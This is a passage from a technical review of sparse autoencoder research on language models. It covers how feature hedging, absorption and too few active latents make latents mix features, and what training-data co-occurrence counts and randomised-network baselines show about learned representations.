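Here P_new δᵢ is the part of the change in the space spanned by the 64 new decoder directions, and P_rand δᵢ is the part in the space spanned by 64 random ones. The subtraction removes overlap due to chance. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model with 2,304 activations at this point, the part of a randomly directed change in the random space would be about √(64/2304), or one-sixth, as long as the whole change. The measure uses decoder directions because absorption changes the encoder of a general latent but not its decoder.

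Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. They trained each SAE on 250 million tokens, added latents, and then trained it on another 250 million. The hedging degree was much higher with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell steeply as the SAEs got wider, but didn't reach zero even at 65,536 latents. The layer and the number of latents active at once mattered much less than the width.

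Some of the fall in hedging degree with width may come from how the measure is defined. Adding 64 latents to an SAE with 128 makes it 50% wider, but adding 64 to one with 65,536 makes it only 0.1% wider. Even if each new feature had been mixed into the same number of old latents in both SAEs, the hedging degree would be far lower in the wide one because it is an average over all old latents. It also rose with the number of added latents, up to about 250, so its value means little unless that number is fixed.

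Random directions are also a lenient comparison, because a language model's activations vary more along some directions than others, and both the new latents and any drift in the old ones probably follow those directions. Some overlap would then occur even without hedging. Shi and colleagues list the hedging paper as a preprint without peer review. The toy model is stronger evidence that a shortage of latents causes mixing, though the hedging degree suggests that this mixing also happens in practice.

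Chanin and colleagues found an example of a hedged latent in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B when they added one latent to the 8,192 it already had. The new latent fired on references to CSS files, which set the style of a web page. The existing latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", a piece of HTML code that web pages use to link to CSS files and other resources. Before the addition, the "rel" latent had apparently carried some of the CSS feature. An analyst could have taken this overlap for the model's own association between the two, but one extra latent was enough to separate them.

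### Absorption

Unlike hedging, absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity and can occur even when every feature has a latent. With nested features such as "short" and "starts with S", absorption lets the SAE activate one fewer latent each time the word "short" appears.

In the four-feature experiment in *A is for Absorption*, absorption affected the encoder and decoder differently. The general latent's decoder still pointed exactly along the general feature, but its encoder had learned to keep the latent from firing when the specific feature was present. The specific latent's encoder responded to the specific feature alone, but its decoder added both features to the reconstruction, so only the decoder merged them. Hedging, by contrast, mixes the features into both the encoder and the decoder.

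The researchers then looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs released by Google DeepMind. One SAE had a latent that fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where a latent for "short" fired instead. To find the model's own direction for "starts with S", they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's activations. The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main S latent's cosine. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent did on other S words, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

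An intervention confirmed that this part of the latent affected the model's answer. The researchers asked the model for the first letter of "short" and measured how strongly it preferred S to other letters. Switching off the "short" latent reduced this preference far more than switching off any other latent. After they removed the probe's direction from the latent, switching it off had no significant effect. The model therefore represented the S in "short" much as it did in other words, and the SAE had combined it with everything else about the word.

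To count cases of absorption, the researchers took words where a probe identified the first letter correctly but the SAE's main latents for that letter stayed off. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling and that latent's direction overlapped with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly. Every SAE they tested showed some absorption, and the rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active latents.

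The count probably misses many cases, because it excludes latents that still fire but more weakly than they should, and words where several latents absorb the feature together. It also covers only spelling and the first 17 or so layers, since the model later moves the letter information to another position in the text. Absorption may not grow with width for every feature. In the embedding models that Peng and colleagues studied, some general features disappeared at intermediate widths but returned in the widest SAEs.

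*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how enlarging an SAE can make a general latent less complete. In an SAE with 300 latents, trained on the activations of a small language model of children's stories, one latent fired on "she", "girl" and names like "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent.

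They also describe SAEs that learn a latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". This can happen even if colour and shape are independent in the data, because firing one latent is sparser than firing two. A merged latent therefore doesn't prove that its parts are correlated in the data, let alone that the model has merged them.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka SAE to prevent absorption. It orders its latents and trains several nested SAEs at once, each of which can use only the latents up to a certain point in the order. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, the main part of the loss is

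Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where the sum runs over a list of sizes, such as 128, 512 and 2,048. The smallest SAE has to reconstruct the input on its own, which favours general features in the early latents. Suppose it includes a latent for female names but none for "Lily". If the general latent stopped firing on "Lily", the smallest SAE would reconstruct that word badly, and a "Lily" latent in a larger SAE couldn't make up for this in the smallest SAE's loss.

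In a toy model with a tree of nested features, a standard SAE showed absorption, while a Matryoshka SAE of the same size closely recovered the true features. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs had lower absorption rates than standard SAEs but slightly worse reconstruction.

Chanin and colleagues point out, though, that the smallest nested SAE is itself a narrow SAE. If it had only one latent, it would be equivalent to the one-latent toy model. For nested features, that latent would include some of the specific feature along with the general one, and the larger SAEs would have the same mixture because they reuse the latent. Matryoshka training therefore reduces absorption but increases hedging.

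Hedging adds a positive amount of each specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption adds a negative amount. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two by giving the inner SAE's loss a weight β. Their test used one general feature, present in 25% of inputs, and three specific features, each present in 15% of the inputs that contained the general one. They started training from the correct solution to see whether the SAE would move away from it. With β at zero, the SAE showed absorption, and with only the inner loss acting on the general latent, it showed hedging. At β = 0.25, the effects nearly cancelled and the SAE stayed close to the correct solution.

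The researchers could find this balance because the three specific features were equally common. When they changed the frequencies to 2%, 20% and 50%, no single weight worked for all three. At the best compromise, the general latent still mixed in some of the most common specific feature and did not respond fully to the rarest.

The researchers trained nested (Matryoshka) SAEs of five sizes on Gemma-2-2B. They weighted each one's loss at 0.75 times that of the next larger one, so the smallest SAE's loss counted 0.75⁴, or about 0.32, times as much as the largest's. This did better than equal weights or a standard SAE on several tests, including how well single latents identified labelled concepts. Higher weights on the smaller SAEs worked better on a test of how cleanly an SAE can remove an unwanted association, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided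 Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add that Matryoshka latents can still be redundant or combine several concepts.

### Too few active latents

An SAE can also mix features when it has enough latents but can't use enough of them at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied this in *Sparse but Wrong*, using a type of SAE that fixes L0, the average number of active latents per input.

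Their smallest model had five features at right angles, each present in 40% of inputs, so an input contained two features on average. One feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with each other. With five latents and an L0 of 2, the SAE recovered every feature. The researchers then started another SAE at the correct solution but set L0 to 1.8. During training, the latents for the four uncorrelated features each took on some of the feature they were all correlated with, but did not mix with each other.

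With a correlation of −0.4, the four latents took on a negative component of the fifth feature, and with no correlation they didn't mix with it. The mixing increased as the correlation got stronger or L0 fell further below 2. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry could end up with a negative component of Harry Potter, because the two topics rarely occur together. An analyst who turned that latent up would also push the model away from Harry Potter.

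In a larger model with 50 features, of which an average of 11 were active at once, an L0 of 5 caused mixing in every latent. An L0 of 18 also caused mixing but left many latents correct. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true feature directions had 4.88, so choosing the SAE with the lower error would have meant rejecting the correct one. The trained SAE had the lower error because it could activate only five latents for about 11 features, and mixed latents let it reconstruct a little of the features it had to leave out.

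Starting training with too low an L0 can also cause lasting errors. An SAE that began with an L0 of 2 and moved gradually to 11 still had many incorrect latents at the end, while one that began at 20 and decreased to 11 recovered the features.

The hedging degree would probably miss much of this mixing, because it measures what old latents lose when the SAE gets wider, and new latents don't help much if the SAE still can't activate enough of them. This may be why Chanin and colleagues found that the number of active latents had only a minor effect. Width and L0 can also interact. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 25 latents for the 50 features, the latents were cleanest at an L0 of about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present at a time. Even then, the latents still contained parts of the features that had no latent of their own.

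### A large experiment that found no mergers

Plascencia's September 2026 experiment seems to conflict with these results. Plascencia trained 3,500 SAEs on synthetic activations with nested features. None of the SAEs merged two features, and none recovered the full set.

He followed a protocol that another researcher had published as an open problem. It groups 256 features into 128 pairs and gives each feature a random direction in 64 dimensions. Each feature normally occurs in 1 in 32 inputs, with a strength between 1 and 2. In a chosen fraction of the pairs, one feature becomes the child of the other and can occur only when its parent does. The protocol varies this fraction, the sparsity penalty and the number of latents (128, 256 or 512), giving 165 combinations with 20 random starting points each.

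The protocol computes every update from all 262,144 training inputs. This is slow, so Plascencia trained only 200 SAEs this way, covering ten of the combinations. He then trained another 3,300 SAEs, covering all 165 combinations, using minibatches, which are small random samples that make each update much faster.

The features counted as recovered if each had its own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95. A latent counted as a merger if it was within 0.05 of a positive combination of two features' directions and had a cosine of at most 0.9 with either one. The 200 SAEs reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, but their latents matched the features poorly. For each combination, Plascencia found the latent closest to each feature and took the median cosine, which ranged from 0.47 to 0.73. I estimate that 256 random directions would give about 0.35, so training had moved the latents towards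 the features, but not far enough to recover them.

Training twice as long made almost no difference at the one combination tested. The number of latents mattered more. At one setting, increasing it from 256 to 512 raised the share of features with a match from 0.1% to 3.6%.

Plascencia's conclusion that no latent came close to any true feature is too strong, because at least one feature had a match in 44 of the 200 SAEs. The 3,300 minibatch runs also include 1,100 with only 128 latents, too few to recover all 256 features.

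Nesting had little effect on how well latents matched features, but it might still matter, because nesting a pair also made the child 32 times rarer. A child can occur only when its parent does, and each has a 1-in-32 chance, so the child occurs in only 1 in 1,024 inputs. An SAE might fail to merge a child with its parent because the child is too rare to affect the loss much, or the effects of nesting and rarity might cancel. Separating the two effects would require comparing nested children with unnested features that are just as rare, which Plascencia proposes as a next step.

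One way to reconcile the experiment with the earlier toy models is to note that Plascencia's definition of a merger excludes most hedging. The latent in the nested one-latent model is 13 degrees from feature 1, a cosine of 0.97, so it would count as a match under his definitions, not a merger. A latent that mixed three features equally wouldn't count as a merger either. The absorbing latent in the four-feature experiment would, because it lies halfway between two features at right angles.

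The SAEs also had far too many active latents, averaging between 75 and 123 per input when the true number of features was between 4 and 8. This count includes even tiny activations. An SAE with more active latents than its input's 64 dimensions can reconstruct that input accurately using many different sets of directions. Absorption is caused by pressure to use fewer active latents, and that pressure had hardly reduced the number in these SAEs. They may be an extreme case of the high L0 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found to produce incorrect features.

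Plascencia suggests other differences. His experiment had one dimension for every four features, while the absorption experiment had 50 dimensions for only four features. He also used a basic SAE without the usual methods for reviving latents that have stopped firing. The proof that merging is optimal assumes two features and the best possible code for each input, whereas a trained SAE computes its code in one step with a learned encoder. The result is therefore evidence against assuming that trained SAEs behave like the best possible dictionary, but it doesn't overturn the smaller experiments in which merging did occur.

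### Checks on a merged latent

When an SAE latent seems to stand for two things, training wider and narrower SAEs on the same activations can help to find the cause. If the second thing fades from the latent as the SAE gets wider, the likely cause is hedging. If a general latent instead stops firing on some inputs it should cover, the likely cause is absorption. Changing only the width can hide one fault while making the other worse, so an analyst needs to check for both.

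The number of active latents (L0) needs to vary as well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, because latents that mix in the same features point in more similar directions. In their toy models, this average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and latents were best at identifying labelled concepts near that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The measure is better at ruling out values that are too low than at finding the best one, since in one layer of Gemma it hardly changed over a wide range of L0.

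Another test is to add a word and see which latents drop out. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared phrases like "shovel" and "yellow shovel". If latents stood for independent features, the ones active on "shovel" should stay active on "yellow shovel", but many did not. In toy models, sufficiently wide SAEs largely passed this test. A failure in a language model is harder to interpret, because the adjective may change the model's own representation of the noun. If an SAE has a fixed number of active latents per input, any new ones that "yellow" activates must also replace others, so the SAE can't pass.

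Comparing the encoder with the decoder can help to distinguish the two faults. For a general feature and a more specific one nested inside it, the toy models give these patterns:

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| General latent's encoder | Includes some of the specific feature | Includes a negative amount of the specific feature |
| General latent's decoder | Includes some of the specific feature | General feature only |
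| Specific feature's own latent | Missing | Responds to the specific feature but adds both |

These patterns are only a guide in a real model, where the encoder and decoder may differ for other reasons. For example, when features overlap, the encoder may need a direction that cancels the interference between them.

The analyst can also look for the missing partner directly, as Chanin and colleagues did with the CSS latent. To do this, the analyst adds latents to the SAE, continues training it both with and without them, and checks whether a new latent takes over one of the two elements while the old latent loses it. If so, the activations contained enough information to separate the elements, and the SAE caused the original merger. If no partner appears, the model may have merged the elements, but the SAE may also still be too narrow, or its training text may contain too few examples of either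 element alone. A linear probe trained on labelled examples of each element alone can then show whether the activations still distinguish them.

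## Evidence from the training text of language models

The experiments with known features worked because the researchers could measure every correlation in the training data. The closest equivalent for a language model is to count words in its training text, which is possible only if the developers have published it. Several groups have compared such counts with what models represent.

### Counting facts in the training data

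In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) investigated why language models represent some kinds of fact in a simple linear form and others in a more complicated one. They studied facts with a subject and an object, such as France and its capital, Paris. They used OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B, whose training text is public, and GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters.

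A language model receives its training text in batches of fixed-length sequences. The researchers counted a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its object appeared in the same sequence. They searched about two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for some 10,000 terms, which took 900 processors about a day. They could reconstruct OLMo's batches in order, so they knew how often each pair had occurred by any point in training. They couldn't do this for GPT-J, so they used an existing index that counts co-occurrences within whole documents. The two methods' counts had a correlation of 0.99 on OLMo's text. The document counts were slightly higher because training splits long documents, so words at opposite ends are never in the same sequence.

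They then tested whether one formula could take the model from any subject of a relation to its object:

o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the list of activations at the subject, taken from a middle layer, and o is the final list, which the model uses to predict its next word. The same matrix W and vector b must work for every pair in the relation, such as France and Paris or Japan and Tokyo. This kind of map is called a linear relational embedding. The researchers estimated W by averaging, over eight examples, how o changes when s changes slightly.

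Their main measure of quality, causality, is the share of cases in which they could use the formula to edit a subject and get a different object. For example, the model normally completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", and a successful edit makes it answer "guitar".

In OLMo-7B, relations consistently had a causality above 0.9 once their subjects and objects had co-occurred about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B, although some relations became linear at lower counts. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish that.

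The OLMo thresholds held at all eight training stages the researchers tested, from 41 billion tokens to two trillion. At a steady rate, a pair that had co-occurred 1,000 times by the earliest stage would have co-occurred about 49,000 times by the last. Common relations could therefore become linear when the model had processed only 2% of its training text.

Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average co-occurrence count, compared with 0.66 with subject frequency and 0.59 with object frequency. But the co-occurrence counts don't correct for chance. Two trillion tokens would make a billion sequences of 2,000 tokens each. Two unrelated words that each appeared in a million of those sequences would appear together in about 1,000 by chance.

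The model can also answer correctly about a relation without representing it linearly. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when the prompt included a few examples, but the causality for this relation was 44%. Stars and their constellations had co-occurred only about 21 times on average. For eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit, the correlation between co-occurrence and causality fell to 0.42. Merullo and colleagues suggest that counting how often two words occur together may be a poor way to count mentions of such relations.

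The study is evidence that frequent co-occurrence is associated with a regular connection between two things, which is a weaker relationship than a merger. It does not show that the model has merged France with Paris, because a formula that leads from one to the other also works if the model represents them separately.

A strong correlation across relations can also leave a good deal of uncertainty about any one pair. The researchers used measurements of the model to predict how often terms occurred in the training text. They fitted the prediction on one model and tested it on another, counting an estimate as correct if it was within a factor of ten. For pairs, the predictions for GPT-J were right 76% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing the average. For OLMo, the figures were 68% and 67%.

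### A circle of months

Several groups have found that language models arrange the months in a circle, as the bag-of-words autoencoder did. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle from word counts. Their theory covers word embeddings, simple models that give each word one fixed list of numbers. They measure co-occurrence with

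M = (P(A,B) − P(A)P(B)) / ½(P(A,B) + P(A)P(B))

This quantity is close to pointwise mutual information (with natural logarithms) when two words occur together about as often as they would by chance, but it can't exceed 2. It is 1.79 for the bell and the bark, which occur together 18 times as often as they would by chance.

An embedding with enough dimensions can reproduce the whole table of M values, at least if the table has no negative eigenvalues. The entry for two words is then the dot product of their vectors. A smaller embedding keeps only the largest patterns in the table, much as principal component analysis does.

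The circle appears if the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. The four seasons make a smaller example. Suppose M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. The table then has four patterns:

| Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter | Size of pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.8 |
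| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |

The largest pattern is the same for every season, so subtracting the average removes it. The next two place the seasons at four evenly spaced points on a circle: spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). Twelve months give twelve points, with neighbours 30 degrees apart. Karkada and colleagues found this arrangement in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of a language model. They use similar reasoning to explain why historical years lie along a curve and why US states form a rough map.

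The embeddings of "June" and "July" can be close even without data on how often the two words appear together. The researchers removed all co-occurrences between months (except "May", which is also a verb and was left out of the test) from a Wikipedia table of 25,000 words and computed new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between them came close to the values the researchers had deleted.

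Information about the months' order survived in their co-occurrences with other words. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" does the reverse. Many words vary with the seasons in this way, and together they create a large pattern in the co-occurrence table. The months' co-occurrences with each other fill only 144 of the table's 625 million entries, so deleting them hardly changes the pattern. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

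The embedding has only 1,000 dimensions, so it keeps the patterns that many words share but loses much of the detail about particular pairs. An embedding with 25,000 dimensions could reproduce the edited table exactly, including the missing entries.

If language models behave in the same way, removing every text in which two words appear together may not separate their representations. Similarly, if the bell and the bark both often occurred with footsteps and visitors' voices, a network trained without the 360 joint clips might still represent them in similar ways because of those shared sounds.

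However, Karkada and colleagues edited a table of counts and didn't retrain a language model on the altered text. A language model can also use context, unlike a fixed embedding. When a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, the circle became more regular from layer to layer. The months keep separate positions on the circle, so their representations are similar but not merged.

### Hierarchies from Wikipedia

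Some word relations form a tree, in which an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. Nava and Wyart (2026) apply the same kind of analysis to these trees in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They take the trees from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and the co-occurrence counts from English Wikipedia.

They first removed every word that WordNet doesn't list as a noun. They then counted pairs of the remaining words that were up to 16 words apart in the same article, giving closer pairs more weight. Because the distance counted only the remaining words, 16 words could cover a much longer stretch of the original text.

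Words closer together in the tree co-occurred more often. On average, M fell by about 71% with each step, following the curve

M = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

where d is the number of steps between the words. Converted back to ratios, this means that a word and its immediate parent meet about 1.8 times as often as chance predicts. For words two steps apart, such as "bird" and "fish" under "animal", the ratio is about 1.18, and at four steps it is only 1.01.

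These small differences are enough to determine the order of the patterns. In an example with two animals, "bird" and "fish", and two plants, "flower" and "tree", words in the same group are two steps apart and words in different groups are four steps apart. The pattern shared by all four words has a size of 2.16, the contrast between animals and plants has a size of 2.11, and the contrasts within each group have a size of 1.80. An embedding with only two dimensions would keep the first two patterns and give "bird" and "fish" the same list of numbers. It would merge two words that relate to the rest of the vocabulary in the same way, even though they occur together only 18% more often than chance predicts and each often occurs without the other.

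Nava and Wyart prove that broad contrasts come before fine ones in any regular tree of this kind, provided M is positive and falls with distance. They tested the prediction on trees of 15 words, sampling up to 5,000 trees for each starting word. They compared the predicted patterns with those in word embeddings and in the language model Gemma 2B. For Gemma, they used the vectors that turn its final activations into a score for each possible next token. Both matched the predictions much better than they did with the words shuffled.

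Earlier work on language models found that subtracting the vector for a general concept from the vector for a more specific one leaves a vector nearly at right angles to the general concept. Other researchers had explained this by how a model uses its concepts, since changing a bird into a fish shouldn't affect whether it is an animal. Using the same calculation, Nava and Wyart obtained nearly identical angles from the fitted co-occurrence curve alone, so the geometry doesn't require a special mechanism for hierarchies.

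The match with Gemma doesn't prove that word counts produced its geometry. Shuffling the words breaks their link with both the counts and meaning, so a model that had learned the hierarchy in some other way could still beat the shuffled comparison. Nava and Wyart also left out words with several competing meanings, for which context matters most.

### Average attention

A language model uses attention to bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, in amounts that depend on the context. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (September 2026) asked how much of this depends only on which tokens tend to appear together. They averaged the attention between each pair of the 1,000 most common tokens over a large sample of web text, then used these averages and the model's weights to predict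 each token's average activations, layer by layer.

They then replaced the attention averages with counts of how often the tokens occur within five words of each other. For comparison, they also ran each token through the network without any context. The table gives the cosine between predicted and actual activations, averaged over layers, where 1 is a perfect match in direction:

| Prediction based on | GPT-2 | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-3-14B |
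|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.907 | 0.830 | 0.816 |
| Co-occurrence counts | 0.834 | 0.724 | 0.258 |
| No context | 0.797 | 0.686 | 0.521 |

Adler and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence reproduces much of the effect of average attention in GPT-2 and Gemma. The last row suggests that it reproduces less, since a prediction with no context is already fairly accurate. Average attention improves on that prediction by 0.110 in GPT-2 and 0.144 in Gemma, and co-occurrence achieves about a third of the gain in GPT-2 and about a quarter in Gemma. In Qwen, co-occurrence does worse than no context. The researchers attribute the large errors there to a numerical instability in the first layer, so the Qwen result is weak evidence either way.

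Co-occurrence may matter more early in training. The researchers took saved copies of three Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and replaced each attention output for the common tokens with an average that depended on which tokens were in the context but not on their order. For about the first 100 training steps, this barely changed how well the models predicted text, even though they were improving quickly. After step 128, or roughly 270 million tokens, the models predicted text less well with the replacement than without it, and the gap grew sharply as they began to use patterns specific to each context.

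Early in training, these models get almost no information from the order of the words around a common token. Later, they gain information that could distinguish two words that appear near similar words. This fits the earlier experiments in which groupings formed before finer distinctions, but Adler and colleagues didn't test whether any particular pair of features separated.

### Words made of several tokens

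The most literal case of learning separate things as one is a word that the model receives in pieces. The tokeniser for Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern" before the model processes it. These pieces have little to do with the word's meaning. Names such as "Star Wars" raise the same problem, except that their pieces are whole words.

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) looked for the point where a model starts to treat a group of tokens, such as a name or a word split into several tokens, as one item. They trained linear probes to identify the current token and its neighbours from the activations at each layer. At most positions the probes could still identify nearby tokens after the early layers, but at the last token of a name or multi-token word their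 accuracy dropped sharply, even for that token itself. The researchers call this erasure, and suggest that the model is replacing information about the individual tokens with a representation of the whole.

They turned the effect into a score for any group of tokens. The score rises when the probes lose tokens inside the group between layers 1 and 9, and falls when they lose tokens outside it. Using 500 Wikipedia articles, they found about 1,800 high-scoring groups for Llama-2-7B, of which 44.9% were words or names of several tokens. The method found only about 1.6% of such words. For Llama-3-8B, whose vocabulary is four times as large, only 5% of the groups were words or names. Many others were longer phrases or pieces of code. It is hard to tell how many of these were errors, because nobody has a list of the groups that a model treats as units.

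Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested more directly whether the last token represents the whole word. They inserted that token's activations from Llama-2-7B into the prompt "Repeat this word twice" as if they were a single token, and checked whether the model wrote out the word. It did so for 64% of words with activations from the best layer. The method failed at every layer for 22.6% of words.

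The model can still produce the tokens that the probes can't find, which is consistent with erasure if the information has changed form. A linear probe may be unable to read "ort" from the representation of "northeastern", while the later layers can still turn that representation back into the word's spelling.

Kaplan and colleagues also considered whether the model was only recognising tokens that often occur together. They made nonwords by shuffling the tokens of real words, and trained a simple classifier to tell real words from nonwords using the model's activations. It was right 89% of the time using the last token but only 61% using the one before it, in words of at least three tokens. They conclude that the model recognises complete words. But a detector of unusual token sequences would also do better at the last token, because it would have more evidence there. In a nonword of three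 tokens, there has been one unlikely join by the second token and two by the third.

Artificial splits are stronger evidence. The researchers split words that normally form a single token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", so the model should rarely have met these sequences in training. Even so, for 93.2% of the split words, the activations at the last piece were closest to the original word in at least one layer. Frequent co-occurrence of those exact pieces can't easily explain this. The model may have learned a more general way to assemble words, perhaps from misspellings and related words.

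Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, split words artificially to find where a model assembles them from their tokens. They compared pairs such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or", which end in the same token. Llama-2-7B reconstructed "poor" well but "error" badly. Copying the output of layer 1's attention from a successful word into an unsuccessful one moved the result about halfway towards the successful word. The same operation on ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat" moved it only 6% of the way. Attention therefore does much more to join the pieces of a word than to join ordinary neighbouring words.

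For pairs that share their beginning, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", copying the attention output had almost no effect. Copying the output of the small feed-forward network that follows attention in the layer closed 53% of the gap. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention carries information about the earlier piece to the last one, where the feed-forward network combines the two. They found the same two stages in twelve models, although some needed up to ten layers.

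A model can fail to assemble a word from its tokens. When researchers split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", the model continued much as it did for the whole word. When they split it into "advance" and "d", the model predicted endings such as "raft", as if the "d" began a new word. All of these tests need a single-token version of the word for comparison, so they can't cover names that always consist of several tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that could help with such names. It gives a multi-token concept its own direction in the model's activations, then tests the label by replacing that direction and checking the effect on behaviour.

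The activations at the last token of a word or name are a merged unit in one respect, but the merger depends on context. Feucht and colleagues found no erasure at "Star" in "Star Wars", where the model has not yet reached the end of the name, and the model can still represent "star" separately in a sentence about astronomy. The merger in a fixed variable, like the one in Beguš's generator, does not vary with context.

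### Limits of counting

Two words can't occur together more often than either one appears, so common words tend to have high joint counts. A model also sees more examples of common words, which could improve its representation of a fact regardless of how often the subject and object occur together. Merullo and colleagues found a higher correlation for joint counts, which suggests that word frequency alone isn't the full explanation. A better test would compare pairs whose words are equally common but occur together at different rates.

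Meaning is harder to hold constant. People write "bird" near "fish" because both are animals, so similar representations could reflect shared meaning, shared contexts or direct co-occurrence. These three causes may be difficult even to define separately for a model that learns only from text. The month experiment separates direct co-occurrence from the other two and shows that similar representations can form without it.

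Joint counts also leave out the examples most relevant to merging, those in which one word appears without the other. Suppose the words in each of two pairs appear together in 1,000 sequences. In the first pair, each word appears in 1,050 sequences, 50 of them without its partner. In the second, each word appears in 100,000 sequences, 99,000 of them without its partner. A threshold based on joint counts treats the pairs alike. In the earlier sparsity calculation, merging lowered an SAE's loss only if one feature occurred with its partner about four times as often as without it. That ratio is 20 for the first pair and about 0.01 for the second.

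Even complete co-occurrence counts only indicate where a model might have learned two things as one feature. A correlation across thousands of word pairs doesn't show that a given direction or detector responds to both members of any one pair, or that the model fails to distinguish them. Merullo and colleagues also make no causal claim, because they lacked the resources to train more models on altered text.

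## Comparisons with untrained and randomised networks

Suppose an SAE latent responds to two words that often occur together in the training text. To test whether the network learned the pair, an analyst can look for a similar latent in a system that could not have learned it. If one appears there too, the input or the measuring method is enough to produce it, so finding it in the trained network is not evidence of learning. The 8.6% chance for Beguš's [s] grouping was a baseline of this kind, calculated by hand. Language models are too complicated for a hand calculation, so researchers build the comparison system and measure it.

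### A phrase detector without learning

A network with random weights still receives real text. It gives each token a random vector, but the same one every time, and its attention still mixes earlier tokens into the current one. Suppose it mixes in ten earlier tokens equally. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", the activations are then roughly

h = w + 0.1s + other tokens

where w is the direction for "Wars" and s is the direction in which attention passes on "Star". Random directions in a wide network are nearly at right angles, so a detector can read the two separately. Let it add the amount of w to ten times the amount of s. "Wars" alone gives 1, an earlier "Star" alone gives 1, and both together give 2. With a threshold of 1.5, the detector fires only when both words are present.

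An SAE trained on this network's activations could learn such a detector, because the SAE learns from the text even though the network has not. The random weights only have to preserve information about which tokens occurred together. The detector would be crude, since it would also fire if "Star" came eight tokens before "Wars".

A latent for one token can also look like a phrase detector if most of its strongest examples contain the same phrase. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) shows a latent from a randomised model that fires on the token "Christian". Two of its three top examples contain the name "Hans Christian Anderson" (spelled that way in the text), and the third contains "Christian leaders". Without the third example, an analyst could easily have labelled the latent a detector for the storyteller's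 name.

### SAEs on randomised language models

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five conditions:

- the trained model;
- the model's original random weights, saved before training;
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens at the start and end of the network;
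- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector each time a token appears, so that even the same word looks different at every occurrence.

The network in the fourth condition retains some of what it learned, because its trained embeddings may already place "June" near "July". The second and third conditions are stricter tests of whether training produced a feature.

For each SAE, a language model wrote explanations of 100 randomly chosen latents. To score an explanation, the researchers marked tokens in short texts, some on which the latent had fired and some on which it had not. A language model then used the explanation to judge which markings were correct. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

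In the largest Pythia model, the interpretability scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near 0.5. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of the trained and randomised models about equally well. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed in larger models. This may be why earlier work on a one-layer transformer, which Heap and colleagues cite, found that the same kind of score separated trained from random weights.

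The choice of baseline affects the comparison, because the re-randomised models resembled the trained one more closely than the original untrained weights did. The researchers suspect this happened because they had matched the size of the re-randomised weights to that of the trained weights.

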